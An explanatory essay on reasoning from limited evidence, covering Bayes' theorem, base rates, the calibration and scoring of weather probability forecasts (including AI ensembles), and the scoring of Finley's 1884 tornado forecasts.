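# Reasoning from limited evidence in weather forecasting, forensic science and arguments about God

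## How incomplete evidence can make a conclusion probable

Induction is reasoning in which the evidence makes a conclusion more or less probable without guaranteeing it. Weather forecasters use it to turn this morning's observations into a chance of rain tomorrow, and forensic scientists use it to judge whether a fingerprint on a bag came from a particular person. Their evidence is incomplete and sometimes wrong, so both have developed standards for stating uncertainty and testing their methods on cases with known answers. Some philosophers argue that the same standards can show whether God probably exists. Others reply that the origin of everything is too unlike tomorrow's weather for the standards to apply.

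Suppose that a house has a fire on 1 night in 1,000. Its smoke alarm sounds in 95% of fires and on 1% of nights without a fire. If the alarm sounds tonight, the probability of a fire is about 8.7%, though it is tempting to say 95%.

### Induction, deduction and Hume's problem

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If there is a fire whenever the alarm sounds, and the alarm is sounding, then there is a fire, and nobody can accept both premises and deny the conclusion without contradiction. But the conclusion contains only what the premises already contained, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. The first premise is also false for real alarms, which sometimes sound when there is no fire.

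*The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that deduction alone cannot support a weather forecast. It also notes that a good induction can have a false conclusion. For example, a forecaster may have every reason to expect sunshine in a summer desert and still be wrong. Learning another true premise can also undo a good induction, though it never weakens a deductive argument. A fire alarm is some reason to believe there is a fire, but the alarm together with a smell of burnt toast may be hardly any reason at all.

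In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, and he found nothing that does. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread always has, which assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Hume could imagine, for example, something that fell from the clouds and looked like snow but tasted of salt. Experience cannot support the assumption either, because arguing that nature will stay regular since it has been regular so far already assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

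Hume continued to rely on induction in everyday life. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation. His own explanation, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, was that custom leads us to expect heat when we see flame, and that no abstract argument will break the habit. This explains why people go on making inductions. Whether those inductions are justified is a separate question, and Henderson surveys later attempts to answer it. P. F. Strawson thought it empty to ask whether induction as a whole is reasonable, because being reasonable just means proportioning belief to evidence. He compared the question to asking whether a country's legal system as a whole is legal. Critics object that conformity to accepted standards is no reason to think the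 next conclusion true. Hans Reichenbach defended induction on practical grounds, arguing that a man who wants fish from an unexplored sea should cast his net, since he may catch something and will certainly catch nothing otherwise. This argument works only if the man has little to lose by casting the net.

Two other replies come closer to what working scientists do. John Norton argues that each induction rests on particular facts about its own subject, not on one assumption about nature that all inductions share. Further inquiry can test those facts, although it will rest on facts of its own. Gerhard Schurz uses mathematical results about prediction to defend weighting the available methods by their past success. In the long run, this approach does as well as the best available method, provided the number of methods is finite.

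Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this answers Hume. Forecasters and forensic scientists can work without settling the question, because his doubt applies equally to every inference from experience. It gives nobody a reason to prefer one forecast to another, and a defence lawyer who raised it against a fingerprint would also be raising it against the alibi. These fields need a way to tell stronger inductions from weaker ones, and they mostly use probability for that.

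### Two meanings of probability

"Probability" has at least two meanings, and the alarm example uses both. In the first sense, a probability is a frequency, such as fires happening on one night in a thousand over a long run of nights. People can count frequencies, but this definition works poorly for single events. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that a coin tossed only once comes up heads either 100% of the time or never, however fair it is. One remedy is to define the probability by an endless imaginary series of tosses, but nobody ever sees such a series. Richard von Mises, who took this approach, accepted that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. By the same reasoning, the probability of a fire tonight has no meaning either.

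The second meaning of probability is degree of belief, or how confident someone is. It applies easily to tonight's weather, one defendant's guilt or the existence of God. But anyone can be confident of anything. Bayesians, who build their account of evidence on degrees of belief, answer that a person's degrees of belief must at least be consistent with each other. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial. If she bets as she believes, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She will then have spent $105 and will collect $100 whether the claim is true or false.

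Coherence of this kind is a weak demand, because one person can be 5% confident of rain and another 90%, and both can be coherent. In practice, people therefore also need frequencies to set and check their confidence. Someone who knows only that the house has a fire on 1 night in 1,000 has good reason to be 0.1% confident of a fire tonight. Forecasters check their confidence afterwards by measuring their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they stated match how often the events happened. Some philosophers recognise a further meaning of probability, the degree to which evidence objectively supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone believes.

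### Base rates and reference classes

The figure of 1 night in 1,000 is a base rate, which is how often something happens in the relevant population or period, before anyone considers the particular evidence. A base rate always comes from a group of similar cases, called the reference class. Most cases belong to many groups, so the same case can have different base rates depending on which group is used. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example using American mortality figures. A randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year, but among Americans aged 75 or over the figure was 8.2%.

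Hume made a similar point about the weather in *Of Probability*. He wrote that January frost is more probable than not in almost every country of Europe, but that the probability varies with the climate and comes close to certainty in the far north. Climate is an obvious way to classify places when estimating the chance of frost, but it is less obvious how to classify a person. A man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 may also be a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and each of these three classes may have its own survival rate. The members of a narrower class resemble him more closely, but there are fewer of them, and a class containing only him yields no useful rate. The figure for the house with the alarm could likewise come from all the houses in the town or only from those with old wiring and a wood stove.

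### Bayes' theorem

The base rate gives the prior probability of a fire, which is its probability before we take the alarm into account. The posterior probability is its probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem relates the two and is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis against its rival are its probability divided by the rival's. If fires happen on 1 night in 1,000, the prior odds of fire against no fire are 1 to 999.

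The alarm enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a stated rival is true. Here that is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. The theorem is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

So the posterior odds are 95 to 999, and the posterior probability is 95 out of 1,094, or about 8.7%. Counting nights gives the same result and makes the reason easier to see.

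| In 100,000 nights | Alarm sounds | Alarm silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fire | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The alarm rarely sounds when there is no fire, but nights without a fire are so common that false alarms outnumber true ones by more than ten to one. An alarm is still strong evidence of a fire, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 8.7%, which is easily high enough to justify getting out of bed. Silence is evidence that there is no fire, since a fire is burning on only 5 of the 98,906 nights when the alarm doesn't sound, or about 1 in 20,000.

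Anyone who answers 95% has confused the probability of an alarm if there is a fire with the probability of a fire if there is an alarm. Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) advises expert witnesses to guard against it in their reports. They should explain that they have compared how probable their observations would be under each of two propositions, and that this comparison alone does not show which proposition is more likely to be true. The court must decide that, using all the other evidence as well.

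The prior can matter as much as the alarm. If a house had a fire on 1 night in 100, the same alarm with the same likelihood ratio would make a fire about 49% probable. If it had one on 1 night in 10,000, the probability would be 0.9%. People who use reference classes with different fire rates will therefore disagree about how probable a fire is after the same alarm.

A likelihood ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. The 1% chance of an alarm without a fire is an average over nights when nothing happens, nights when somebody burns the toast and nights when the battery is failing. Suppose that burnt toast sets off the alarm 90% of the time, while a fire sets it off 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for fire against burnt toast is then 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so the alarm barely helps to distinguish between them. Evidence that is very strong against one rival can be nearly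 worthless against another, so a likelihood ratio means little unless its author names the rival. The odds of fire against burnt toast give the probability of a fire only if those are the only two possibilities.

### A second alarm

Suppose a second alarm in the house, just as reliable as the first, is also sounding. If the alarms are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The odds of a fire rise from 95 to 999 to 9,025 to 999, and the probability rises from 8.7% to about 90%. Together the alarms make a fire very probable, although neither would make it probable alone. Arguments that combine many small pieces of evidence, in court or about God, owe much of their appeal to this kind of arithmetic.

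The calculation requires the alarms to be "independent" in the sense that, on nights with a fire, whether one sounds makes no difference to the chance that the other does, and the same is true on nights without a fire. If there is no fire, for example, the second alarm must have its usual 1% chance of sounding even when the first has already gone off. Someone who doesn't know whether there is a fire should still become more confident of hearing the second alarm after hearing the first, because both respond to fires.

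The second condition fails if burnt toast can set off both alarms. If toast causes nine in ten of the first alarm's false alarms, and its smoke always reaches both alarms, then when the first goes off without a fire, the second also goes off about 90% of the time instead of 1%. The chance that the second sounds in a fire is still 95%, so its likelihood ratio, once the first has sounded, falls from 95 to about 1.06. The second alarm then raises the probability of a fire only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Even if toast caused only half the false alarms, the second alarm would raise the probability to only about 15%, far below 90%.

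Testing the alarms one at a time would not reveal that they depend on each other, because each is still as reliable as before. The same problem arises when two witnesses have read the same newspaper, or when a second examiner knows what the first concluded. Counting such evidence twice, as if it were independent, multiplies the odds by far too large a number.

### Where the numbers come from

Every number in the alarm example could come from records. An engineer could light test fires and count how often the alarm responds, the household could keep a diary of false alarms, and the fire service could supply a base rate for similar houses. Likelihoods are often easier to establish than priors. *Bayes' Theorem* points out that people with very different priors can agree on likelihoods when they know how often the evidence occurs if the hypothesis is true, or when the hypothesis logically entails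 the evidence.

An expert's opinion needs to be assessed in the same way as the alarm. *The Influence of Validation Data* (2024), a paper on forensic science, examines how people who receive an expert's opinion can work out their own likelihood ratio for it instead of deferring to the expert. To do this, a juror has to ask how often such an expert declares a match when there is one, and how often the expert declares a match when there is none. The Forensic Science Regulator expects experts to state clearly which data they used to form an opinion.

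Priors are harder to set when there is no record to count. Coherence alone does not determine them. After seeing a hundred black ravens, a person can coherently become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending on the prior. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want stricter limits, and many have turned to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who knew nothing about houses might list "fire" and "no fire" and give a fire 50%. If she listed "kitchen fire", "electrical fire" and "no fire" instead, she would give it 67%. Henderson reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior based on pure reason, and that the prior can be seen as where assumptions about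 the world enter the calculation. The difficulty is greatest for a hypothesis such as the existence of God, because there is no population of universes to count.

The formula gives an answer to just as many decimal places when its inputs are guesses as when they are measurements. Anyone assessing a storm forecast, a DNA match or an argument for God therefore needs to find out what justifies the numbers used.

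## A 70% chance of rain: how the number is made and checked

Weather forecasters publish probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained, so they can check their forecasts against a long record. Few other people who use probabilities can do this. The most familiar forecast is the probability of precipitation, usually called the chance of rain.

### What the percentage means

In the United States, a 70% chance of rain means a 70% chance that at least 0.01 inch (0.25 mm) of rain or melted snow will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. According to the National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast*, the area is generally a county and the period is normally 12 hours. In forecasts without numbers, "likely" means 60% or 70%.

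The figure does not measure how long the rain will last, how heavy it will be or what share of the county will get wet. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* points out that it may rain for only a minute even after a 100% forecast.

Many people still read it in one of these ways. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where a majority gave the meteorologists' answer, that rain follows in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. People in the European cities preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area", and thought the meteorologists' answer the least appropriate. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the misreadings to a missing reference class, since the forecast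 doesn't specify what the percentage is a percentage of.

Meteorologists describe the reference class in different ways. A Washington Post meteorologist quoted in NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014) explained a 20% chance as rain in two of every ten "weather situations like it". But the National Weather Service warns that the figure is not a count of how often the same weather pattern brought rain in the past. The two statements are compatible. Forecasters don't usually get 70% by finding a hundred similar days and counting the wet ones, but if their forecasts are calibrated, it will rain about 70% of the time when they say 70%. To check a 70% forecast, one therefore groups it with all the same forecaster's other 70% forecasts.

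Companies can also define the figure differently. The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster and website, used to publish the highest chance of rain in any single hour between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., according to Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008). If two of those hours each had a 50% chance of rain, independently, and the others had none, the published figure would be 50%, but the chance of rain at some time in the day would be 75%.

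### From observations to a published figure

A weather centre combines recent observations into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer model then calculates how the atmosphere will change. The observations have gaps and errors, the model is approximate, and small errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic. A single run of the model would predict rain or no rain at a given place, without indicating how reliable the prediction is.

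Since 1992, the major centres have therefore run their models many times, varying the starting conditions or the model slightly each time. Together these forecasts form an ensemble, and their spread shows the uncertainty. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now produces 51 forecasts four times a day, reaching 15 days ahead, as Kocsis and Baran describe in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, builds its detailed UK ensemble of 18 forecasts by combining three from each of six consecutive hourly runs.

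The next step is to count the forecasts that predict rain. If 35 out of 50 forecasts have at least 0.01 inch of rain in a particular town during the period, the raw probability of rain there is 70%. The Met Office's software works this way, calculating the share of forecasts that exceed each of a set of thresholds (Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*).

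This share can be a poor estimate of the chance of rain. All 50 forecasts come from the same model, so if the model makes showers too easily, all 50 will be too wet. Ensembles also tend to be too narrow, so the actual weather falls outside their range too often. Forecasters correct both faults by studying past errors. For rain, the simplest correction is to look up past cases when 70% of the forecasts showed rain. If it rained in only 60% of those cases, the centre should publish 60%.

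For temperature, a standard correction replaces the ensemble with a bell curve:

corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The variance measures how spread out the forecasts are. The centre chooses the values of a, b, c and d that would have produced the best scores over recent weeks. For example, if the model has been running a degree too cold, the first line adds the degree back. If temperatures have often fallen outside the ensemble's range, the second line widens the curve. The corrected probability of exceeding a threshold is the share of the curve above it. Rain needs a curve of a different shape because the amount is often exactly zero.

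Many centres then combine several models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. Suppose a centre gives its better model 80% of the weight and another model 20%. If the first model's probability of rain is 75% and the second's is 50%, the weighted average is 70%.

In some organisations a human forecaster changes the result before it reaches the public. Bickel and Kim report that forecasters at The Weather Channel in the 2000s did this indirectly, by changing the description of a day from, say, "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", after which software adjusted the numbers to fit. Many services also round the probability to the nearest 10%.

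### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

If the day stays dry after a 70% forecast, the forecaster has not necessarily made a mistake, because three in ten such days should be dry. Checking calibration takes a large set of forecasts. From February 1963 to January 1965, forecasters at the US Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office used their own judgement to put a probability on rain at the city's airport. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, compared their probabilities with what happened. These are the results for forecasts covering the period 12 to 24 hours ahead:

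| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Followed by rain | Share followed by rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| Under 10% | 781 | 22 | 3% |

The halves appear because Stallard split forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the rows on either side. The calibration is impressive, but with only 32 forecasts of 70%, luck alone would typically shift the share of wet days by about eight percentage points.

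A reliability diagram shows the same information as a graph, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. According to the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of specialists in checking forecasts, points below the diagonal mean that the stated probabilities were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low.

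Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Rain fell in 18% of the Philadelphia periods, so a forecaster who said 18% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over the two years but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasts must also be sharp, which means their probabilities tend to be near 0% or 100%. But sharpness depends only on the probabilities stated, so a reckless forecaster can be sharp without being accurate.

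Resolution, which is harder to fake, measures how much the frequency of rain differs from one stated probability to another. It was high in Philadelphia, where rain followed 3% of the lowest forecasts and 89% of the highest. Forecasts can have high resolution and still be badly calibrated. If a forecaster said 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one, anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the forecasts and predict the rain perfectly.

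### The Brier score

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that reflects both calibration and resolution. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it rains and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't.

A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% might be tempted to say 100% to sound more decisive, or 50% to be safe. Both would make her expected score worse:

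| Stated chance | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Expected score if she believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the score for rain by 0.7 and the score for a dry day by 0.3. For 100%, that is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. The same pattern holds for any belief. If she believes the probability is p and says q, her expected score is:

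p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part depends only on her belief, so she cannot change it by changing her forecast. The second part is zero if her forecast matches her belief and grows with the gap between them. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the size of the difference, without squaring, her expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating. Nkuiate and colleagues report a consensus among forecasters to use only proper scores.

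The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends on the weather and is greatest where rain falls half the time. Reliability, despite its name, penalizes poor calibration. It is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often rain followed it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, and it lowers the score.

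In the Philadelphia counts, uncertainty is about 0.147, the reliability penalty is less than 0.001 and resolution is 0.058. Adding the penalty to uncertainty and subtracting resolution gives a Brier score of about 0.09. Someone who always said 18% would have had no reliability penalty and no resolution, and so would have scored 0.147.

A forecaster can get a low Brier score without any skill. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a person who always says 1% will score about 0.01 without knowing anything about the weather. Meteorologists therefore report skill, the percentage by which forecasts improve on the score of a simple reference, usually the base rate. The Philadelphia forecasters improved on the 18% forecast by about 39%. Stallard used a base rate of 22.5% from the previous 20 years and found a 41% improvement. For forecasts 36 to 48 hours ahead, the improvement was only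 5%. Most of the loss was in resolution, because the forecasters were much worse at telling wet periods from dry ones.

### A test with 12.8 million forecasts

Bickel, Floehr and Kim ran a much larger test in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011). Every day from November 2008 to October 2010, they collected the chances of rain that the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and the company CustomWeather published for 734 weather stations across the United States. They compared the resulting 12.8 million forecasts with the stations' rainfall records.

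The table gives skill relative to the base rate. The cool season runs from October to March. The researchers used National Weather Service forecasts only up to three days ahead.

| Days ahead | National Weather Service, cool season | National Weather Service, warm season | Weather Channel, cool season | Weather Channel, warm season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 36% | 42% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 30% | 37% | 28% |
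| 3 | 33% | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| 5 | – | – | 15% | 13% |
| 7 | – | – | 6% | 4% |
| 8 | – | – | −4% | −9% |
| 9 | – | – | −8% | −15% |

The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight or nine days ahead scored worse than forecasting the base rate would have. The comparison gave the base rate a slight advantage, because it was calculated from the same two years and nobody could have known it exactly in advance. But CustomWeather's forecasts also scored worse than the base rate from seven days ahead onwards, and by 14 days they were 20% to 27% worse.

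These forecasts failed because they were much too sharp. Forecasts should move towards the base rate as the day being forecast gets further away, since there is less evidence to justify anything else. The Weather Channel's warm-season forecasts for eight and nine days ahead varied more than its forecasts for the next day. The longer-range forecasts did contain a little information, and Bickel and colleagues calculate that correcting the calibration would have made the skill positive at every range.

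The researchers also applied a strict test of calibration. They calculated the range in which the frequency of rain would fall 99% of the time if the stated probability were right. With 10,000 forecasts of 70%, for example, this range runs only from about 69% to 71%. Most of the National Weather Service's probabilities failed. Among its warm-season forecasts for the next day, only those of 10% and 90% passed, though those of 20% and 30% came very close. In the middle of the scale, it rained more often than forecast, and adding five points to every forecast from 40% to 80% would have improved them. The test was somewhat too strict because it treated the forecasts as independent, even though one storm can bring rain to many stations.

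The forecasts were still useful despite these failures. The Weather Service's gain from resolution was about ten times its penalty for poor calibration, which is why its next-day forecasts did 36% to 47% better than the base rate. How much an error matters depends on the decision. When The Weather Channel forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it forecast 80%. Someone planning a picnic would probably do the same thing at 70% as at 84%, but an electricity company might not.

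### Why The Weather Channel avoided 50%

The Weather Channel hardly ever gave a 50% chance of rain. In an earlier study of 42 American locations between 2004 and 2006, Bickel and Kim found that, when forecasting eight days ahead, it forecast a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. The company deliberately avoided 50% because it thought people would take it to mean that the forecaster had no idea whether it would rain.

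But a forecaster with no idea should state the base rate, which was about 22% in the larger study. A 50% forecast is more than double that, so it is a strong claim about the weather. By the formula above, saying 60% while believing 50% adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Saying 60% with very little evidence did more damage. In the earlier study, whatever the forecast for nine days ahead, it rained no more than 32% of the time, so each 60% forecast at that range added at least 0.08 to the expected score.

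Other distortions were probably accidental. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim suspect the software that turned forecasters' descriptions into numbers, because it seems to have treated all "dry" forecasts, those below 30%, as nearly equivalent. Overall, the forecasters added a good deal of skill, but they rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, and beyond that point the quality dropped sharply. The National Weather Service did not display a 0% chance and usually left out 10% as well. Bickel and colleagues counted these blanks as 0%, as they thought most readers would, and this must have made its forecasts look too dry on average.

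There can be good reasons to exaggerate a risk. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of fog at an airport, where missing an event is so serious that many false alarms may be worth accepting. This works if every user has the same costs. When users have different costs, they can decide for themselves if the forecaster gives the probability without exaggeration. If it costs a builder $100 to cover fresh concrete and rain would do $1,000 of damage, covering it pays whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A gardener with less to lose can wait for 60%. Neither can make this calculation properly if the forecaster has already raised the number to be safe.

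### AI ensembles

Traditional weather models solve physical equations, while AI models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. ECMWF has run an AI ensemble alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. The AI system makes forecasts about ten times faster and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. Its developers trained it to do well on a proper score, which in effect adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. In principle, training on this score should encourage calibrated probabilities.

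The AI ensemble has needed correction, as the physics-based one has. Kocsis and Baran compared the two systems' wind speed forecasts at 9,246 weather stations around the world in the autumn of 2025. Before correction, both ensembles were much too narrow, and the AI ensemble scored about 4% worse. Neither did as well as a simple forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations. They then corrected both ensembles using the errors from the previous 60 days. After that, both beat the simple forecast up to 11 days ahead. The gap between them was small, and the physics-based system was clearly ahead mainly in the first few days. Correction therefore made more difference than the choice between AI and physics. Some of the AI system's disadvantage may come from its coarser grid, which has points about 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics-based system. ECMWF upgraded both systems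 in May 2026, so the exact differences may have changed.

AI ensembles can also improve a blend. Nkuiate and colleagues combined ECMWF's AI ensemble with the Met Office's physics-based UK ensemble and tested the temperature forecasts at British sites from November 2024 to January 2025. The Met Office ensemble was better than the AI one up to four days ahead, but the blend beat both at every range from one to five days because the two models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. Blending the Met Office ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based one worked about as well. Blending ECMWF's two ensembles helped less, probably because the AI model was trained on a historical record made with the physics-based model and so shared some of its errors.

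In a further experiment, the researchers corrected the AI ensemble and a global Met Office ensemble separately before blending them, which improved the result. Correcting the blend again improved it further, especially for the first few days. The second correction helps because an average of calibrated forecasts is not necessarily calibrated. If the base rate of rain is 22% and two models with entirely independent evidence both give a 70% chance, their average is 70%, but Bayes' theorem gives about 95%. Real models share much of their evidence, so the right probability would be lower than 95%, and past results are the best guide to how much lower.

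Neither study tested the chance of rain, and AI models have had particular trouble predicting rain. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) examined a related ECMWF model that makes a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Over Europe in 2023, an early version predicted less than 1 mm of rain too often and more than 10 mm too rarely. It also predicted negative amounts. The developers changed the model to treat negative amounts as zero during training, which largely removed the excess light rain. An ensemble with the same fault would overstate the chance of rain, because as little as 0.25 mm counts as rain.

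In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from ECMWF's AI ensemble and two Google systems, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM combines AI with physical equations. For each place, they checked whether 12-hour rainfall and temperature fell within the range that should have contained them 90% of the time. Most of the ranges were too narrow, although some of NeuralGCM's rainfall ranges were too wide.

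To fix this, they adjusted the range after every result. They widened later ranges by nine small steps whenever the weather fell outside a 90% range, and narrowed them by one step whenever it fell inside. These adjustments balance when the range contains the weather nine times out of ten. Within days, coverage was typically within one percentage point of the target, and the overall scores hardly changed. But the method guarantees the right coverage only on average over all kinds of weather, and the improvement for extreme rainfall was marginal.

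## Forecasting rare storms: tornadoes in 1884 and Hurricane Isaias in 2026

Rain is common enough for forecasters to check their probabilities within a year or two. Violent storms are much rarer, and scoring forecasts of them by counting how many were right gives misleading results. Meteorologists learned this from the tornado forecasts that John Finley, a US Army sergeant, began making in March 1884.

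### Finley's 2,803 forecasts

Finley's forecasts covered 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Twice a day until the end of May, he studied the latest weather maps and stated whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. When he checked his results, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results:

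| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (96.6%). Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle later credited Finley with "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration" of how worthless such percentages are.

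Finley did have skill, however. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts made at random would have produced about two hits on average, whereas Finley had 28. A few of his false alarms may also have been tornadoes that nobody reported, because he relied on some 800 reporting stations, which he considered too few for such a large area.

### Gilbert's score and Peirce's score

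Gilbert proposed a score that gives no credit for lucky hits and almost none for the easy forecasts of no tornado:

Gilbert score = (hits − chance hits) ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses − chance hits)

For Finley this is (28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8), or about 0.22. In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another:

Peirce score = share of tornadoes forecast − share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm

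Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes (54.9%) and gave false alarms on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one (2.6%), so his Peirce score is about 0.52. Peirce interpreted this to mean that Finley's results were what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52% of the forecasts and someone guessing at random had made the rest.

Perfect forecasts score 1 on both measures, and a person who never forecasts a tornado scores 0. But the measures treat false alarms differently. Gilbert's score counts a false alarm as heavily as a miss. Peirce's score rises by 1/51 for each extra hit and falls by only 1/2,752 for each extra false alarm, so one extra hit offsets nearly 54 extra false alarms. If Finley had issued another 100 tornado forecasts, 10 of them correct and 90 false alarms, his Peirce score would have risen to 0.69 and his Gilbert score would have fallen to 0.16.

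Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's is the only existing skill score suited to events such as tornadoes and avalanches. They note that missing a severe event is usually far worse than giving a false alarm, and Peirce's score favours forecasters who err on the side of warning. But the ratio of 54 to 1 depends only on how rare tornadoes were in Finley's districts. It would be the same if tornadoes did no damage, so the score cannot be used to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting.

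### A likelihood ratio of 21 and a 28% chance

Dividing the two percentages in Peirce's score gives the likelihood ratio for a tornado forecast. Finley forecast a tornado on 54.9% of the occasions when one occurred and 2.6% of the occasions when none did, so the ratio was about 21. The prior odds of a tornado were 51 to 2,752. Multiplying them by 21 gives odds of 28 to 72, or a 28% probability of a tornado when Finley forecast one.

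Finley's tornado forecasts were therefore strong evidence that a tornado would occur, even though one probably wouldn't. They raised the probability of a tornado from 1.8% to 28%, much as the smoke alarm raised the probability of a fire from 0.1% to 8.7%. His forecasts of no tornado lowered the probability of a tornado to about 0.9%.

Meteorologists measure his false alarms in two ways, with confusingly similar names. The "false alarm rate" is 2.6%, the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast a tornado. The "false alarm ratio" is 72%, the share of his tornado forecasts that no tornado followed. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, warns against mixing them up. Doing so transposes the conditional, and could lead someone to think that his tornado forecasts were wrong only 2.6% of the time.

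### When a small probability justifies a warning

Someone betting on the weather after one of Finley's tornado forecasts should have bet against a tornado. Deciding whether to take precautions is different, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. The builder's 10% threshold for covering fresh concrete was one case of a general rule, which is to act when:

probability > cost of protection ÷ loss avoided

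Protection costs the same whether or not the storm comes. Going without it costs, on average, the probability of the storm multiplied by the loss that protection would have avoided. Protection is worth buying when it costs less than going without it.

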